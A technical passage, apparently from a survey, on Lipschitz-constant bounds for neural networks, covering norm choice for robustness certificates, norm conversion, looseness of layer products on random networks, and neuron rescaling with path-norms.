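*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if a model relies on many weak features, an ℓ∞ perturbation can push all of them in the harmful direction at once. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, with each weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. A perturbation of size ε can change the score by up to 30.7ε in ℓ∞, 0.55ε in ℓ2 and 0.01ε in ℓ1. If the score instead depends on one input with weight 1, the change is at most ε in all three norms.

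### Reasons for choosing a norm

Many researchers choose a norm mainly because others use it. Tsuzuku and colleagues chose ℓ2 because it is one of the most common metrics. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) describe ℓ∞ in similar terms in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most certification problems in deep learning concern ℓ∞, but in 2025 Cullen and colleagues treated ℓ2 as the usual case and said that recent work had begun to move away from it.

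The available methods also influence the choice of norm. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, gives an ℓ2 radius when the noise is Gaussian. The method of Latorre and colleagues requires a unit ball that polynomial inequalities can describe, and for ℓ∞ these inequalities are −1 ≤ ti ≤ 1 for each coordinate.

Latorre and colleagues give one reason for using ℓ∞, citing evidence that networks robust in ℓ∞ also tend to be robust under the Wasserstein distance, which they consider a more plausible measure of what people notice. This distance measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into another. But the evidence is about how networks behave in practice, so an ℓ∞ certificate doesn't guarantee anything about Wasserstein perturbations outside its ball.

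A more basic objection is that no ℓp ball matches the set of changes that should not affect the label. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a photograph of a rose hip. The fruit was still recognisable after noise, motion blur or a change of saturation, each with an ℓ∞ norm of 240/255, but another perturbation with the same norm turned the photograph into an image of a different class. An ℓ∞ ball that excludes this image also excludes the blur, and if the ball is enlarged to include both, a classifier that gives the photograph's label to the whole ball misclassifies the image.

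Small camera movements cause the same problem. Cullen and colleagues note that ℓp threat models are unlikely to cover rotations and translations. In an extreme case, shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere. The ℓ∞ distance between the two images is then 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image. The mismatch can be even greater outside image recognition. *SoK* (2026), which concerns fact-checking, observes that people who spread disinformation paraphrase, crop and re-caption material, and that almost none of these changes fit in a small ℓ∞ ball.

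Muthukumar and colleagues propose measuring how far a perturbation moves an image toward training images of other classes. This measure varies from image to image, so it cannot replace the norm in a layer product, which uses the same norm at every input. Others measure distance with a neural network trained to imitate human judgements of similarity, but Muthukumar and colleagues point out that attackers can fool those networks too.

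These objections limit what an ℓp certificate can establish, but certificates for small balls are still useful. A classifier that changes its answer when every pixel changes by 1% has a fault, however it handles blurred images. For such small changes, ℓp norms have the advantage that anyone can compute them to check whether a perturbation is inside the ball.

### Converting between norms

A certificate in one norm always implies one in another, though sometimes with a much smaller radius. For any vector a with d entries,

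‖a‖∞ ≤ ‖a‖2 ≤ ‖a‖1 ≤ √d · ‖a‖2.

The first inequality holds because the sum of squares includes the largest square. The second holds because squaring |a1| + … + |ad| gives all the squares plus nonnegative products. The third is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the absolute values of a and a vector of d ones.

Now let a be the gradient of a single-output network with d inputs, such as the gap between two scores. As shown earlier, the Lipschitz constant for an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ input norm is the largest ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm of the gradient, respectively. Taking the maximum over all inputs therefore gives

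Lip1 ≤ Lip2 ≤ Lip∞ ≤ √d · Lip2.

The ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls of the same radius, so an upper bound on Lip∞ is also an upper bound on Lip2 and Lip1, and a radius certified in ℓ∞ also holds in ℓ2 and ℓ1. To cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of √d · ε, the ℓ2 norm of the ball's corners, and an ℓ1 certificate needs a radius of d · ε. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule that an ℓp certificate of radius r covers an ℓq ball of the same radius if q < p, and one of radius d^(1/q − 1/p) · r if q > p.

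The factor √d is a worst case, reached only when all entries of the gradient have the same size. If only k entries are nonzero and these have equal size, the ratio of the gradient's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm is √k. But an ℓ2 certificate bounds only the ℓ2 norm, so anyone converting it has to assume √d.

The true constants always follow this order, but the layer products may not. In Example B above, the ℓ∞ product was 1 and the ℓ2 product was √n, so the ℓ∞ product gives the larger ℓ2 radius. Let P1, P2 and P∞ be the products for the score gap between two classes. All the entries in a row of the following table are valid Lipschitz bounds for that row's ball, and the smallest gives the largest radius:

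| Ball to certify | From the ℓ1 product | From the ℓ2 product | From the ℓ∞ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | P1 | P2 | P∞ |
| ℓ2 | √d · P1 | P2 | P∞ |
| ℓ∞ | d · P1 | √d · P2 | P∞ |

Which entry is smallest depends on the weights, and in some wide, deep networks √d · P2 is smaller than P∞.

### What the conversion costs on images

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55.4. Files store each value as one of 256 levels, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. A common ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, which lets each value change by up to eight steps. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74, to cover that ℓ∞ ball.

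An ℓ2 ball of that size also contains perturbations that the original ℓ∞ threat model excludes. For example, turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, a perturbation with ℓ2 norm √3, or about 1.73. The converted certificate must therefore also guarantee that such changes don't affect the prediction.

In the other direction, dividing a common ℓ2 radius of 36/255 by 55.4 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.65/255, less than one brightness step. The ℓ2 certificate covers a one-step change to any 1,296 of the 3,072 values, since √1,296 = 36, but not to all of them.

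The cost rises with the number of input values:

| Dataset and image size | d | √d | ℓ2 radius needed for ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ radius covered by ℓ2 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 28 | 0.88 | 1.29/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 | 0.65/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 388 | 12.2 | 0.09/255 |

The size of the visible change that a given ℓ2 radius allows also depends on the image's resolution. Replacing each pixel of an image and its perturbation with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels leaves the perturbation's appearance and ℓ∞ norm unchanged, but doubles its ℓ2 norm and quadruples its ℓ1 norm.

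With few inputs, the loss from conversion can be tolerable. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies classifiers of network traffic in ℓ2, although its threat model limits each feature separately, as ℓ∞ does. On one dataset, raising the required ℓ2 radius from 0.05 to 0.187 reduced the share of samples both correctly classified and certified from 76.2% to 69.4% for one model and from 67.5% to 55.0% for another. This increase is a factor of about 3.74, or √14, which is what converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 requires for 14 features. The paper still names the norm mismatch as the most important limit on its guarantee.

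### Inputs in different units

A radius is meaningful only relative to the scale of the inputs. Many image classifiers subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If the smallest standard deviation is 0.2, a radius of 0.1 in the rescaled values guarantees a radius of only 0.02 in the original values. The division has an operator norm of 1/0.2 = 5 in all three norms, and merging it into the first layer can tighten the bound, as with batch normalisation.

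In tabular data, one column may contain ages in years and another incomes in dollars, so an ordinary ball with ε = 1 allows a change of one year or one dollar. A weighted norm gives each input i its own tolerance si by measuring the vector (δ1/s1, …, δd/sd). In weighted ℓ∞, the ball of radius 1 is a box in which input i can change by up to si.

A layer product can account for a different tolerance sᵢ on each input by multiplying column i of the first weight matrix by sᵢ before computing the operator norm. The later layers stay the same. For example, suppose a score is 0.5 times age plus 0.0004 times income, with tolerances of 2 years and $1,000. The ℓ∞ operator norm of the unscaled weights is 0.5004. An unweighted ball needs a radius of 1,000 to cover the income change, and the bound on the score's change is then 500.4 because the ball also includes age changes of 1,000 years. With the scaled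 weights, the bound is 0.5 × 2 + 0.0004 × 1,000 = 1.4.

Once the tolerances are part of the first layer, the conversions above apply to the rescaled inputs. The factor √d stays the same, so rescaling does not reduce the loss from using an ℓ2 certificate for an ℓ∞ threat. Rescaling also does not show whether a given radius is large for the data. Cullen and colleagues note that a ball of radius 2 might contain all the other samples in a dataset or none of them, and they recommend reporting certified radii with enough context to tell the difference.

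## Why random weights make row and column sums so loose

Row and column sums use absolute values, so weights of opposite sign add instead of cancelling. In a network with random weights, most of these contributions actually cancel, so each hidden layer makes the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ products too large by a factor that grows with the network's width. The spectral norm accounts for signs, and its overestimate per hidden layer does not grow with the width. Random networks are worth studying because training starts from them and researchers now know roughly how large their true Lipschitz constants are.

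### How the signs cancel

The sum of n independent random signs, each +1 or −1, usually has a size of about √n, because the variances of independent terms add and each variance is 1. The sum of their absolute values is n. With 10,000 terms, the signed sum usually has a size of about 100, while the absolute values sum to 10,000.

For a single matrix, the row-sum bound is exact even though it ignores signs, because an input whose signs match one row attains it. The bound becomes loose with a second matrix. Suppose W1 and W2 are 10,000 × 10,000 matrices of random signs, with no ReLU between them. Each has row-sum norm 10,000, so the ℓ∞ product is 100 million. But each entry of W2W1 is a sum of 10,000 random signs, with an average absolute value of about 80, so the row sums of W2W1 are only about 800,000. The ℓ∞ product is therefore about 125 times too large. To reach 100 million, a single input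 with entries of ±1 would have to match every row of W1, up to an overall change of sign, and random rows are too different from each other to allow this. Column sums behave similarly, so the ℓ1 product is also about 125 times too large.

The spectral norm of such a matrix is much smaller. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) states that if the entries of a large N × n matrix are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, its largest singular value is close to √N + √n. Each matrix in the example therefore has a spectral norm of about 200, and the ℓ2 product is 40,000. The spectral norm of W2W1 is about 26,000, so the ℓ2 product overestimates it by a factor of only 1.5.

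Even in small random networks, the layer product is looser in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2. In *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, Combettes and Pesquet (2019) generated 1,000 random ReLU networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. In ℓ2, the formal global Lipschitz constant averaged 45% of the layer product. Pintore and Després repeated the experiment in ℓ∞, where the constant averaged 14% of the product and was at most 28% across 1,000 networks.

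### The true constants of wide random networks

*Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) works out how the true Lipschitz constant grows with the size of the network. The networks have d inputs, one output and L hidden layers of N neurons each. The weights are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2/N), except in the last matrix, where the standard deviation is 1. This is a variant of He initialisation, a common way of setting the starting weights, and it keeps the squared length of a vector the same on average as it passes through a hidden layer and its ReLU.

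For wide networks without biases, the Lipschitz constant with an ℓp input norm is, up to constant factors and with high probability,

√(d · ln(eL)) for p from 1 up to 2, and

d^(1 − 1/p) · √(ln(eL)) for p from 2 to ∞.

Depth has very little effect on the true constant, since the factor √(ln(eL)) = √(1 + ln L) is 1 for one hidden layer and about 2.4 for 100. Apart from this factor, the constant is about √d in both ℓ1 and ℓ2, and about d in ℓ∞. The theorem requires a width of at least C · d · L⁶ · ln(eL), where C is a constant that Dirksen and colleagues do not specify.

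The gradient at a single input helps explain the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results. It behaves much like a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, so its ℓ2 norm is about √d and its ℓ1 norm is proportional to d. These dual norms determine the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ constants, respectively. Taking the maximum over all inputs raises these values only by the factor √(ln(eL)).

The ℓ1 result is more surprising because the ℓ1 constant depends on the largest entry of the gradient, and the largest of 100 standard normal numbers is usually between 2 and 3, well below √100 = 10. But the Lipschitz constant covers the worst input, and the slope along one coordinate varies greatly between inputs. The largest of M independent standard normal numbers is about √(2 ln M), so if the network has around e^d inputs with nearly independent slopes, the largest slope is of order √d.

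The proof makes this precise by comparing outputs on either side of many well-separated inputs. Deeper networks can distinguish inputs only about 1/L apart. This raises the number of usable inputs to roughly (eL)^d, which produces the logarithm in the theorem. An earlier version of the paper had no logarithm in its lower bounds, and for p below 2 it required a width that grew faster than exponentially with depth. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra suggested the new approach and drafted the proof, which Dirksen and colleagues checked and rewrote.

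Biases cannot make the constant smaller. Far from the origin they become negligible relative to the signals in the network, so the network with biases has slopes at least as steep as the network without them. The lower bounds therefore hold for any biases. If the biases come from a fixed symmetric distribution with a bounded density and no heavy tails, such as a normal distribution, the upper bounds hold with √L + √(ln N) in place of √(ln(eL)), again for sufficiently wide networks. This leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds, except for networks with one hidden layer, where they match up to a constant factor for any biases.

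### The products at initialisation

The layer products of the same networks take only a short calculation. The absolute value of a normal random number with mean 0 is on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. A row of a hidden N × N matrix therefore has an absolute sum of about

N · 0.80 · √(2/N) ≈ 1.13 √N.

Its columns have the same sum. The law for singular values gives a spectral norm of √(2/N) · 2√N = 2√2, or about 2.83. The first and last matrices work in the same way, except that each column of the last matrix has only one entry, so its column-sum norm is the largest of N absolute values. To leading order, the norms are:

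| Matrix | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, N × d | √2 · (1 + √(d/N)) | 1.13 d/√N | 1.13 √N |
| Each of L − 1 hidden, N × N | 2√2 | 1.13 √N | 1.13 √N |
| Last, 1 × N | √N | 0.80 N | √(2 ln N) |

Now take d = 100 inputs and L = 3 hidden layers of N = 10,000 neurons. There are four weight matrices, two of which are square. The estimates of the true constants below leave out the theorem's unknown constant factors and √(ln(eL)), which is about 1.4 here.

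| | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First matrix | 1.56 | 1.13 | 113 |
| Two hidden matrices together | 8 | 12,700 | 12,700 |
| Last matrix | 100 | 7,980 | 4.3 |
| Layer product | 1,240 | 115 million | 6.2 million |
| True constant, roughly | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Looseness ratio, roughly | 120 | 1.1 million | 600,000 |

These ratios are illustrative, since they combine the theorem's growth rates with a separate calculation of the products. The example network is also narrower than the theorem requires. For d = 100 and L = 3, d · L⁶ · ln(eL) is about 153,000 before multiplying by C. But a wider network would have larger ratios. With three hidden layers, making the network 100 times wider multiplies the ℓ2 ratio by about 9 and the other two by at least 1,000.

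The ℓ2 ratio of 120 has two sources. A hidden matrix multiplies the length of a typical vector by √2, and the ReLU then removes about half of the squared length, so the typical length does not change. The spectral norm is 2√2 because it measures the stretch in the direction the matrix stretches most and excludes the ReLU. Together with the first matrix, this contributes a factor of about 12, whereas Dirksen and colleagues show that the true Lipschitz constant of the hidden layers combined stays bounded in sufficiently wide networks.

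The remaining factor of 10 comes from the last matrix, a single row with Euclidean length 100. The product is calculated as if a change in the last hidden layer could point straight along this row. But for a given on/off pattern, changes to the 100 inputs can move the 10,000-dimensional hidden vector only within a subspace of at most 100 dimensions. The part of a random row that lies in that subspace has a length of only about 10.

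The ℓ2 product is still a poor bound for deep networks. Ten more hidden layers would multiply it by about 33,000, while the true constant would barely change. The same ten layers would multiply the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ products by more than 10^20.

With random weights, a bound that treats the layers jointly is still loose if it ignores the signs of the weights. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (2020) multiplies the two weights along each path from an input through a hidden neuron to the output, then adds up the absolute values of the results. This sum is an upper bound on the ℓ∞ constant and never exceeds the ℓ∞ product. With the initialisation above, however, both bounds are about 0.9 · d · √N to leading order, while the true constant is of order d. For 10,000 hidden neurons, both are roughly 90 times too large.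 The path sum improves on the product when some neurons have much larger weights than others, but in a wide random network the row sums are nearly equal, so the two bounds are nearly the same.

### Using the ℓ2 product for an ℓ∞ certificate

Multiplying an ℓ2 bound by √d gives an ℓ∞ bound. In the example, this is 10 × 1,240 = 12,400, compared with 115 million from the row sums. For the same margin, the converted bound therefore certifies an ℓ∞ radius about 9,200 times larger.

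The conversion adds almost no looseness here because the true ℓ∞ constant is itself about √d times the true ℓ2 constant. This ratio is within a constant factor of its maximum because the entries of a random network's gradient are similar in size. The converted bound therefore has about the same looseness ratio as the ℓ2 product, roughly 120.

This comparison does not depend on the theorem or its width condition. Both 12,400 and 115 million are upper bounds on the same constant, so the row-sum product must be at least 9,200 times too large. The same reasoning applies to ℓ1, except that an ℓ2 bound is also an ℓ1 bound without any conversion factor, so the column-sum product of 6.2 million must be at least 5,000 times too large.

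For a randomly initialised network of this size, the spectral norm is therefore the best of the three norms for all three threat models. Each additional hidden layer multiplies its advantage over the row sums by about 0.4√N, which is 40 in the example. Training can change the signs and sizes of the weights, so the comparison may differ for a trained network.

### When nothing cancels

In the opposite case, all of the network's weights are nonnegative. Every path from an input to an output then has a nonnegative weight, and switching a neuron off can only remove contributions. No entry of the Jacobian can exceed the corresponding entry of the matrix product WK · … · W1, so the formal constant is the norm of that product. Combettes and Pesquet prove this for ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and other standard norms.

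The true constant has the same value if some region of inputs turns on every neuron. Large positive inputs do this whatever the biases are, as long as each neuron has at least one positive incoming weight. If inputs are limited to a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 1, strongly negative biases can prevent this.

The ℓ∞ norm of the plain product is the largest output when a vector of ones passes through the weight matrices without biases. For example, if W1 = [[3, 0], [0, 1]] and W2 = [1, 1], the vector (1, 1) becomes (3, 1) and then 4, so the true ℓ∞ constant is 4. The row-sum product is 3 × 2 = 6, which is too large because it treats both hidden neurons as if they had the larger row sum. The row-sum product is exact when all rows within each matrix have the same sum.

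Nearly all of the looseness in the random network above came from the signs of the weights. If each weight is replaced with its absolute value, the row-sum product is still 115 million, but the true ℓ∞ constant rises from about 100 to about 115 million, so the looseness ratio falls from 1.1 million to roughly 1. The spectral norm of each hidden matrix rises from 2.83 to about 113, and √d times the ℓ2 product becomes about 144 million. The two bounds, 115 million and 144 million, are too close to tell which is better, because these figures use average row sums and the largest row sum in the first matrix is about 30% above the average.

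With nonnegative weights, the row sums can also be clearly better, as in Example B above, where only the ℓ∞ product is exact. That network has a single input (d = 1), so converting the ℓ2 product to ℓ∞ doesn't change it.

Some networks with negative weights also avoid cancellation. Combettes and Pesquet show that a network does so if every neuron can be assigned a sign, with all input neurons sharing the same sign, so that each weight's sign is the product of the signs of the two neurons it connects. All paths to a given output then have the same sign, and the formal constant is again the norm of the plain matrix product. But the true constant may be smaller, because the neurons may never all be on together. For instance, the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) meets the condition but has a formal constant of 2 and a true constant of 1.

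## Rescaling neurons and multiplying absolute values

A layer product is loose partly because it depends on which weights represent the network's function. Many different sets of weights define the same function and so share its Lipschitz constant, but their layer products can differ by arbitrarily large amounts. Rescaling each neuron before multiplying the norms can tighten the bound while keeping it valid. A simple formula gives the best scales in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but finding them in ℓ2 takes numerical optimisation.

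### One function, many products

For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels that factor. This operation, called diagonal rescaling, leaves the network's function unchanged.

Rescaling a neuron can change the layer product a great deal. For f(x) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), with W1 = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and W2 = [1, 1], the product is exact in all three norms, at 2 in ℓ∞, √2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ1. Rescaling the first neuron by c = 1,000 gives W1 = [[1000, 0], [0, 1]] and W2 = [0.001, 1]. The product is now 1,001 in ℓ∞ and about 1,000 in the other two norms.

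Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that rescaling can make the ℓ2 product of a ReLU network arbitrarily large, and their argument works in any norm. As the scaling factor c grows, one row of the first matrix grows too, which increases that matrix's norm. The norm of the second matrix cannot fall to zero, because the other neurons' outgoing weights stay the same. The argument needs a layer with at least two working neurons, because with only one, the factors c and 1/c cancel and the product does not change.

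Rescaling neurons is also useful outside Lipschitz bounds. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) proposes rescaling a trained network to make its weights and biases smaller, which tightens the constants that an optimisation solver needs to represent each ReLU.

### The best scaling for ℓ∞

Suppose every input changes by at most 1. Let v0 be a vector of ones, and for each layer let

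vi = |Wi| v(i−1),

where |Wi| is the matrix Wi with every entry replaced by its absolute value. By the triangle inequality, neuron j of layer i cannot move by more than entry j of vi. The row-sum product is cruder, since it allows every neuron in a layer to move as far as the most sensitive one.

Now divide the incoming weights and bias of each hidden neuron by its entry of vi, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. The weight wjk from neuron k to neuron j becomes wjk · v(i−1),k / vi,j, so the absolute row sum for neuron j is

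(|wj1| · v(i−1),1 + |wj2| · v(i−1),2 + …) / vi,j = vi,j / vi,j = 1.

Every matrix except the last then has row-sum norm 1. The output neurons have to keep their scale, so the absolute row sums of the last matrix are the entries of |WK| v(K−1), or vK. The whole layer product is therefore the largest entry of vK. Since multiplying a nonnegative matrix by a vector of ones gives its row sums, this is

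‖ |WK| · … · |W2| · |W1| ‖∞,

the ℓ∞ norm of the absolute-value product.

No other rescaling gives a smaller ℓ∞ product. Let W̃1, …, W̃K be the weight matrices after any diagonal rescaling. Each factor multiplies one matrix and divides the next, so all the factors cancel in the absolute-value product:

|W̃K| · … · |W̃1| = |WK| · … · |W1|.

The norm of a matrix product is at most the product of the norms, and a row-sum norm does not depend on signs. Hence

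‖ |WK| · … · |W1| ‖∞ ≤ ‖ |W̃K| ‖∞ · … · ‖ |W̃1| ‖∞ = ‖W̃K‖∞ · … · ‖W̃1‖∞.

The right-hand side is the layer product of the rescaled network, so the absolute-value product is a lower bound on the layer product for every rescaling. Scaling by vi attains this bound.

We cannot divide by an entry of vi that is zero. Such an entry means that no path of nonzero weights connects the inputs to the corresponding neuron, so the neuron's output is constant. Deleting the neuron and adding its constant contribution to the next layer's biases leaves both the function and the absolute-value product unchanged. For example, if W1 is a column with entries M and 0, and W2 = [0, M], the function is constant and the absolute-value product is 0, but the row-sum product is M².

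One forward pass computes this bound without building the rescaled network. The pass takes a vector of ones as input, replaces each weight with its absolute value and drops the biases. It can still use ordinary convolutions, whereas rescaling each pixel separately would make the filter's weights differ between positions. At a max-pooling layer, the pass can take the largest entry of v in each window, because the maximum of several numbers never changes by more than the largest change among them.

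The bound also holds for other activations whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value, such as tanh. Rescaling a tanh neuron changes the function, but Kuang and colleagues apply the scaling factors to the Jacobian instead. The activation slopes form a diagonal matrix in the Jacobian, and diagonal matrices commute, so the factors cancel as before.

### A worked example, and the ℓ1 version

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons, one output and no biases:

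W1 = [[4, −2], [1, 1]], W2 = [[1, 3], [−1, 2]], W3 = [1, −2].

The largest absolute row sums are 6, 4 and 3, so the ℓ∞ product is 72. The forward pass gives v1 = (6, 2), then v2 = (6 + 3 · 2, 6 + 2 · 2) = (12, 10), and finally v3 = 12 + 2 · 10 = 32. Dividing each hidden neuron by its entry turns the matrices into

[[2/3, −1/3], [1/2, 1/2]], [[1/2, 1/2], [−3/5, 2/5]] and [12, −20].

The first two matrices have row-sum norm 1 and the last has 32, so the product is 32. The true Lipschitz constant is 18, because the gradient is (11, −7) when all the neurons are on and has a smaller ℓ1 norm everywhere else. Rescaling has reduced the looseness ratio from 4 to about 1.8.

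For ℓ1, the same method works from the outputs back to the inputs, because the column-sum norm of a matrix is the row-sum norm of its transpose. It starts with a vector of ones at the outputs and multiplies by |WK|ᵀ, then |WK−1|ᵀ, and so on. This gives each hidden neuron a number that bounds the total change in the outputs when the neuron's value changes by one unit. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by this number, and dividing its outgoing weights by it, gives every matrix except the first a column-sum norm of 1. The layer product becomes ‖ |WK| · … · |W1| ‖1, and the same proof shows that no rescaling gives a smaller product.

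In the example, the backward pass gives (1, 2) for the second hidden layer, (3, 7) for the first and (19, 13) for the inputs. The best ℓ1 product is therefore 19, down from 50 before rescaling, while the true constant is 11. The two norms need different scalings of the first hidden layer, division by (6, 2) for ℓ∞ and multiplication by (3, 7) for ℓ1.

Example B above, in which a network copies one input to n neurons and uses only the first, had an ℓ1 product of n and an ℓ2 product of √n. Shrinking the incoming weights of the unused neurons toward zero brings both products down to 1, the true constant, so the advantage of ℓ∞ there came entirely from the choice of scale. In Example A, however, no rescaling brings the ℓ∞ product of 4 closer to the true constant of 2, because it already equals the absolute-value product.

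### The path-norm

For a network with one output, the ℓ∞ norm of the absolute-value product is the path-norm. It extends the previous section's path sum from one hidden layer to any depth. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) introduced it in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* to study how well networks generalise to new data. They showed that, in layered networks, limiting the path-norm is equivalent to limiting the norm of each neuron's incoming weights. *Path-SGD* (2015) uses the path-norm for training, because ordinary gradient descent behaves differently on rescaled copies of the same network.

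Definitions of the path-norm differ for networks with several outputs. *Hidden Synergy* (Biswas, 2024) sums over the paths to all outputs, which bounds the Lipschitz constant from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. The largest sum for any single output is enough to bound the constant from ℓ∞ to ℓ∞. *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of path-norms that covers both cases. It also extends the comparison with layer products to networks with skip connections, pooling and biases. Its rescaling algorithm goes through the neurons in order, dividing each neuron's incoming weights by their norm and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same norm. If the network has no biases and the norm is ℓ1, this gives the scaling by vi.

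Their path-norm counts biases as extra paths, which a Lipschitz bound can leave out because biases do not vary with the input. It also adds up all the entries in a max-pooling window. Gonon and colleagues point out that this can make the result too large by a factor equal to the number of entries.

A later paper by the same group, *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (2024), argues that a good bound should be easy to compute and give the same value for all rescaled copies of a network. Taking the minimum of a bound over all rescalings always makes it invariant, but that minimum may be hard to compute. For the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ layer products, the formula gives the minimum directly. The group computed the path-norm of ResNet18 in 15 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

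With one hidden layer, the row-sum product equals the path-norm if all rows of the first matrix have the same absolute sum. *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* calls this the worst case because the path-norm offers no improvement, while Biswas calls it the best possible case for the product. The large random network in the previous section is close to this case in ℓ∞. Its ℓ1 product, however, falls from 6.2 million to about 1.2 million, still far above the ℓ2 product of 1,240. It falls because the old bound used the largest weight in the last matrix, while the new one uses a value close to the average.

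A path-norm can still be enormous in a trained network. Gonon and colleagues computed a value of 1.3 × 10^30 for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, and the values for deeper ResNets were too large for standard 32-bit numbers. Nineteen rounds of removing small weights and retraining reduced the ResNet18 value to about 10^17.

### Why the formula fails in ℓ2

The proof for ℓ∞ relies on the row-sum norm staying the same when a matrix's entries are replaced by their absolute values. The spectral norm can change. For [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], it rises from √2 to 2. If two layers both have this weight matrix, their ℓ2 layer product is √2 · √2 = 2, but the product of their absolute-value matrices is [[2, 2], [2, 2]], which has spectral norm 4. The spectral norm of the absolute-value product is therefore not a lower bound on the ℓ2 layer product.

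The norm ‖ |WK| · … · |W1| ‖2 is instead an upper bound on the best ℓ2 product that rescaling can achieve. Let x be the unit vector that |WK| · … · |W1| stretches most, and let y be the unit vector in the direction of its output. Passing x forward through the absolute-value matrices gives a vector hi at each hidden layer, and passing y backward through their transposes gives gi. If all the entries are positive, we can divide neuron j of layer i by √(hi,j / gi,j). Each rescaled absolute-value matrix then maps the vector with entries √(hi,j · gi,j) at one layer to a multiple of the corresponding vector at the next, and its transpose maps that vector back to a multiple of the first. A positive vector with this property must be the one that the matrix stretches most, because the matrix has no negative entries. The spectral norms therefore multiply to exactly ‖ |WK| · … · |W1| ‖2, and restoring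 the signs cannot increase them. Zero entries require a limit, as in Example B.

Nonnegative weights have no signs to restore, so the best rescaling gives a bound equal to the norm of WK · … · W1 in all three norms. This is the formal constant, so rescaling closes the gap that comes from treating layers separately. In the earlier example with W1 = [[3, 0], [0, 1]] and W2 = [1, 1], dividing the first neuron by 3 lowers the ℓ∞ product from 6 to 4 and the ℓ2 product from 4.24 to √10 ≈ 3.16, which are the true constants.

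For weights of mixed sign, the ceiling may be lower than the original ℓ2 product or far higher. In the three-matrix example, the ceiling is 23.0, the original product is 36.4, and the true constant is 13.0. In the large random network, the ceiling is about 11.5 million and the original product is 1,240.

In general, finding the best ℓ2 scaling requires searching over one factor per hidden neuron. By Hadamard's three-lines theorem, the logarithm of each rescaled spectral norm is a convex function of the logarithms of the factors, so any local minimum of the product of these norms is also a global minimum.

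### Rescaling a trained network in ℓ2

Kuang and colleagues tried this search on an MNIST classifier with three weight matrices and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They trained it to 97% test accuracy using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. They then set all 200 scaling factors to 1 and minimised the squared ℓ2 product with a standard quasi-Newton optimiser, which estimates curvature from successive gradients.

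The comparison method is ECLipsE, which uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. Instead of passing a single number from layer to layer, as a layer product does, ECLipsE passes a matrix that limits how far the hidden vector can move in each direction. It also uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1.

| Bound on the ℓ2 constant | Value | Time |
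|---|---|---|
| Layer product, original weights | 26.78 | not reported |
| Layer product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling closed 54% of the gap between the layer product and ECLipsE in about a ninth of the time. Two of the paper's authors developed ECLipsE, so the comparison is unlikely to understate ECLipsE's performance. But the table covers only one small network, and its figures do not give a looseness ratio because the true constant is unknown. Kuang and colleagues say the remaining gap almost disappears in other settings, such as when an adaptive optimiser trains the network, but they give no numbers.

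LipSDP, an older semidefinite method, has one version with a multiplier for each neuron and another with one for each layer. Kuang and colleagues note that rescaling does not affect the first version's bound but can loosen the second's. When a semidefinite bound beats an unscaled layer product, some of its advantage may therefore come from handling scale better, an improvement that simple rescaling could also provide.

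### Two tests in ℓ∞

Pintore and Després measured the absolute-value product on the 1,000 small random networks described earlier. In ℓ∞ it averaged 0.55 times the layer product and ranged from 0.29 to 0.80. In layers this narrow, some neurons have much larger row sums than others by chance, so rescaling helps more than in wide random networks. The formal constant averaged 0.14 times the layer product, so even with the best rescaling, the average bound was almost 4 times the average formal constant.

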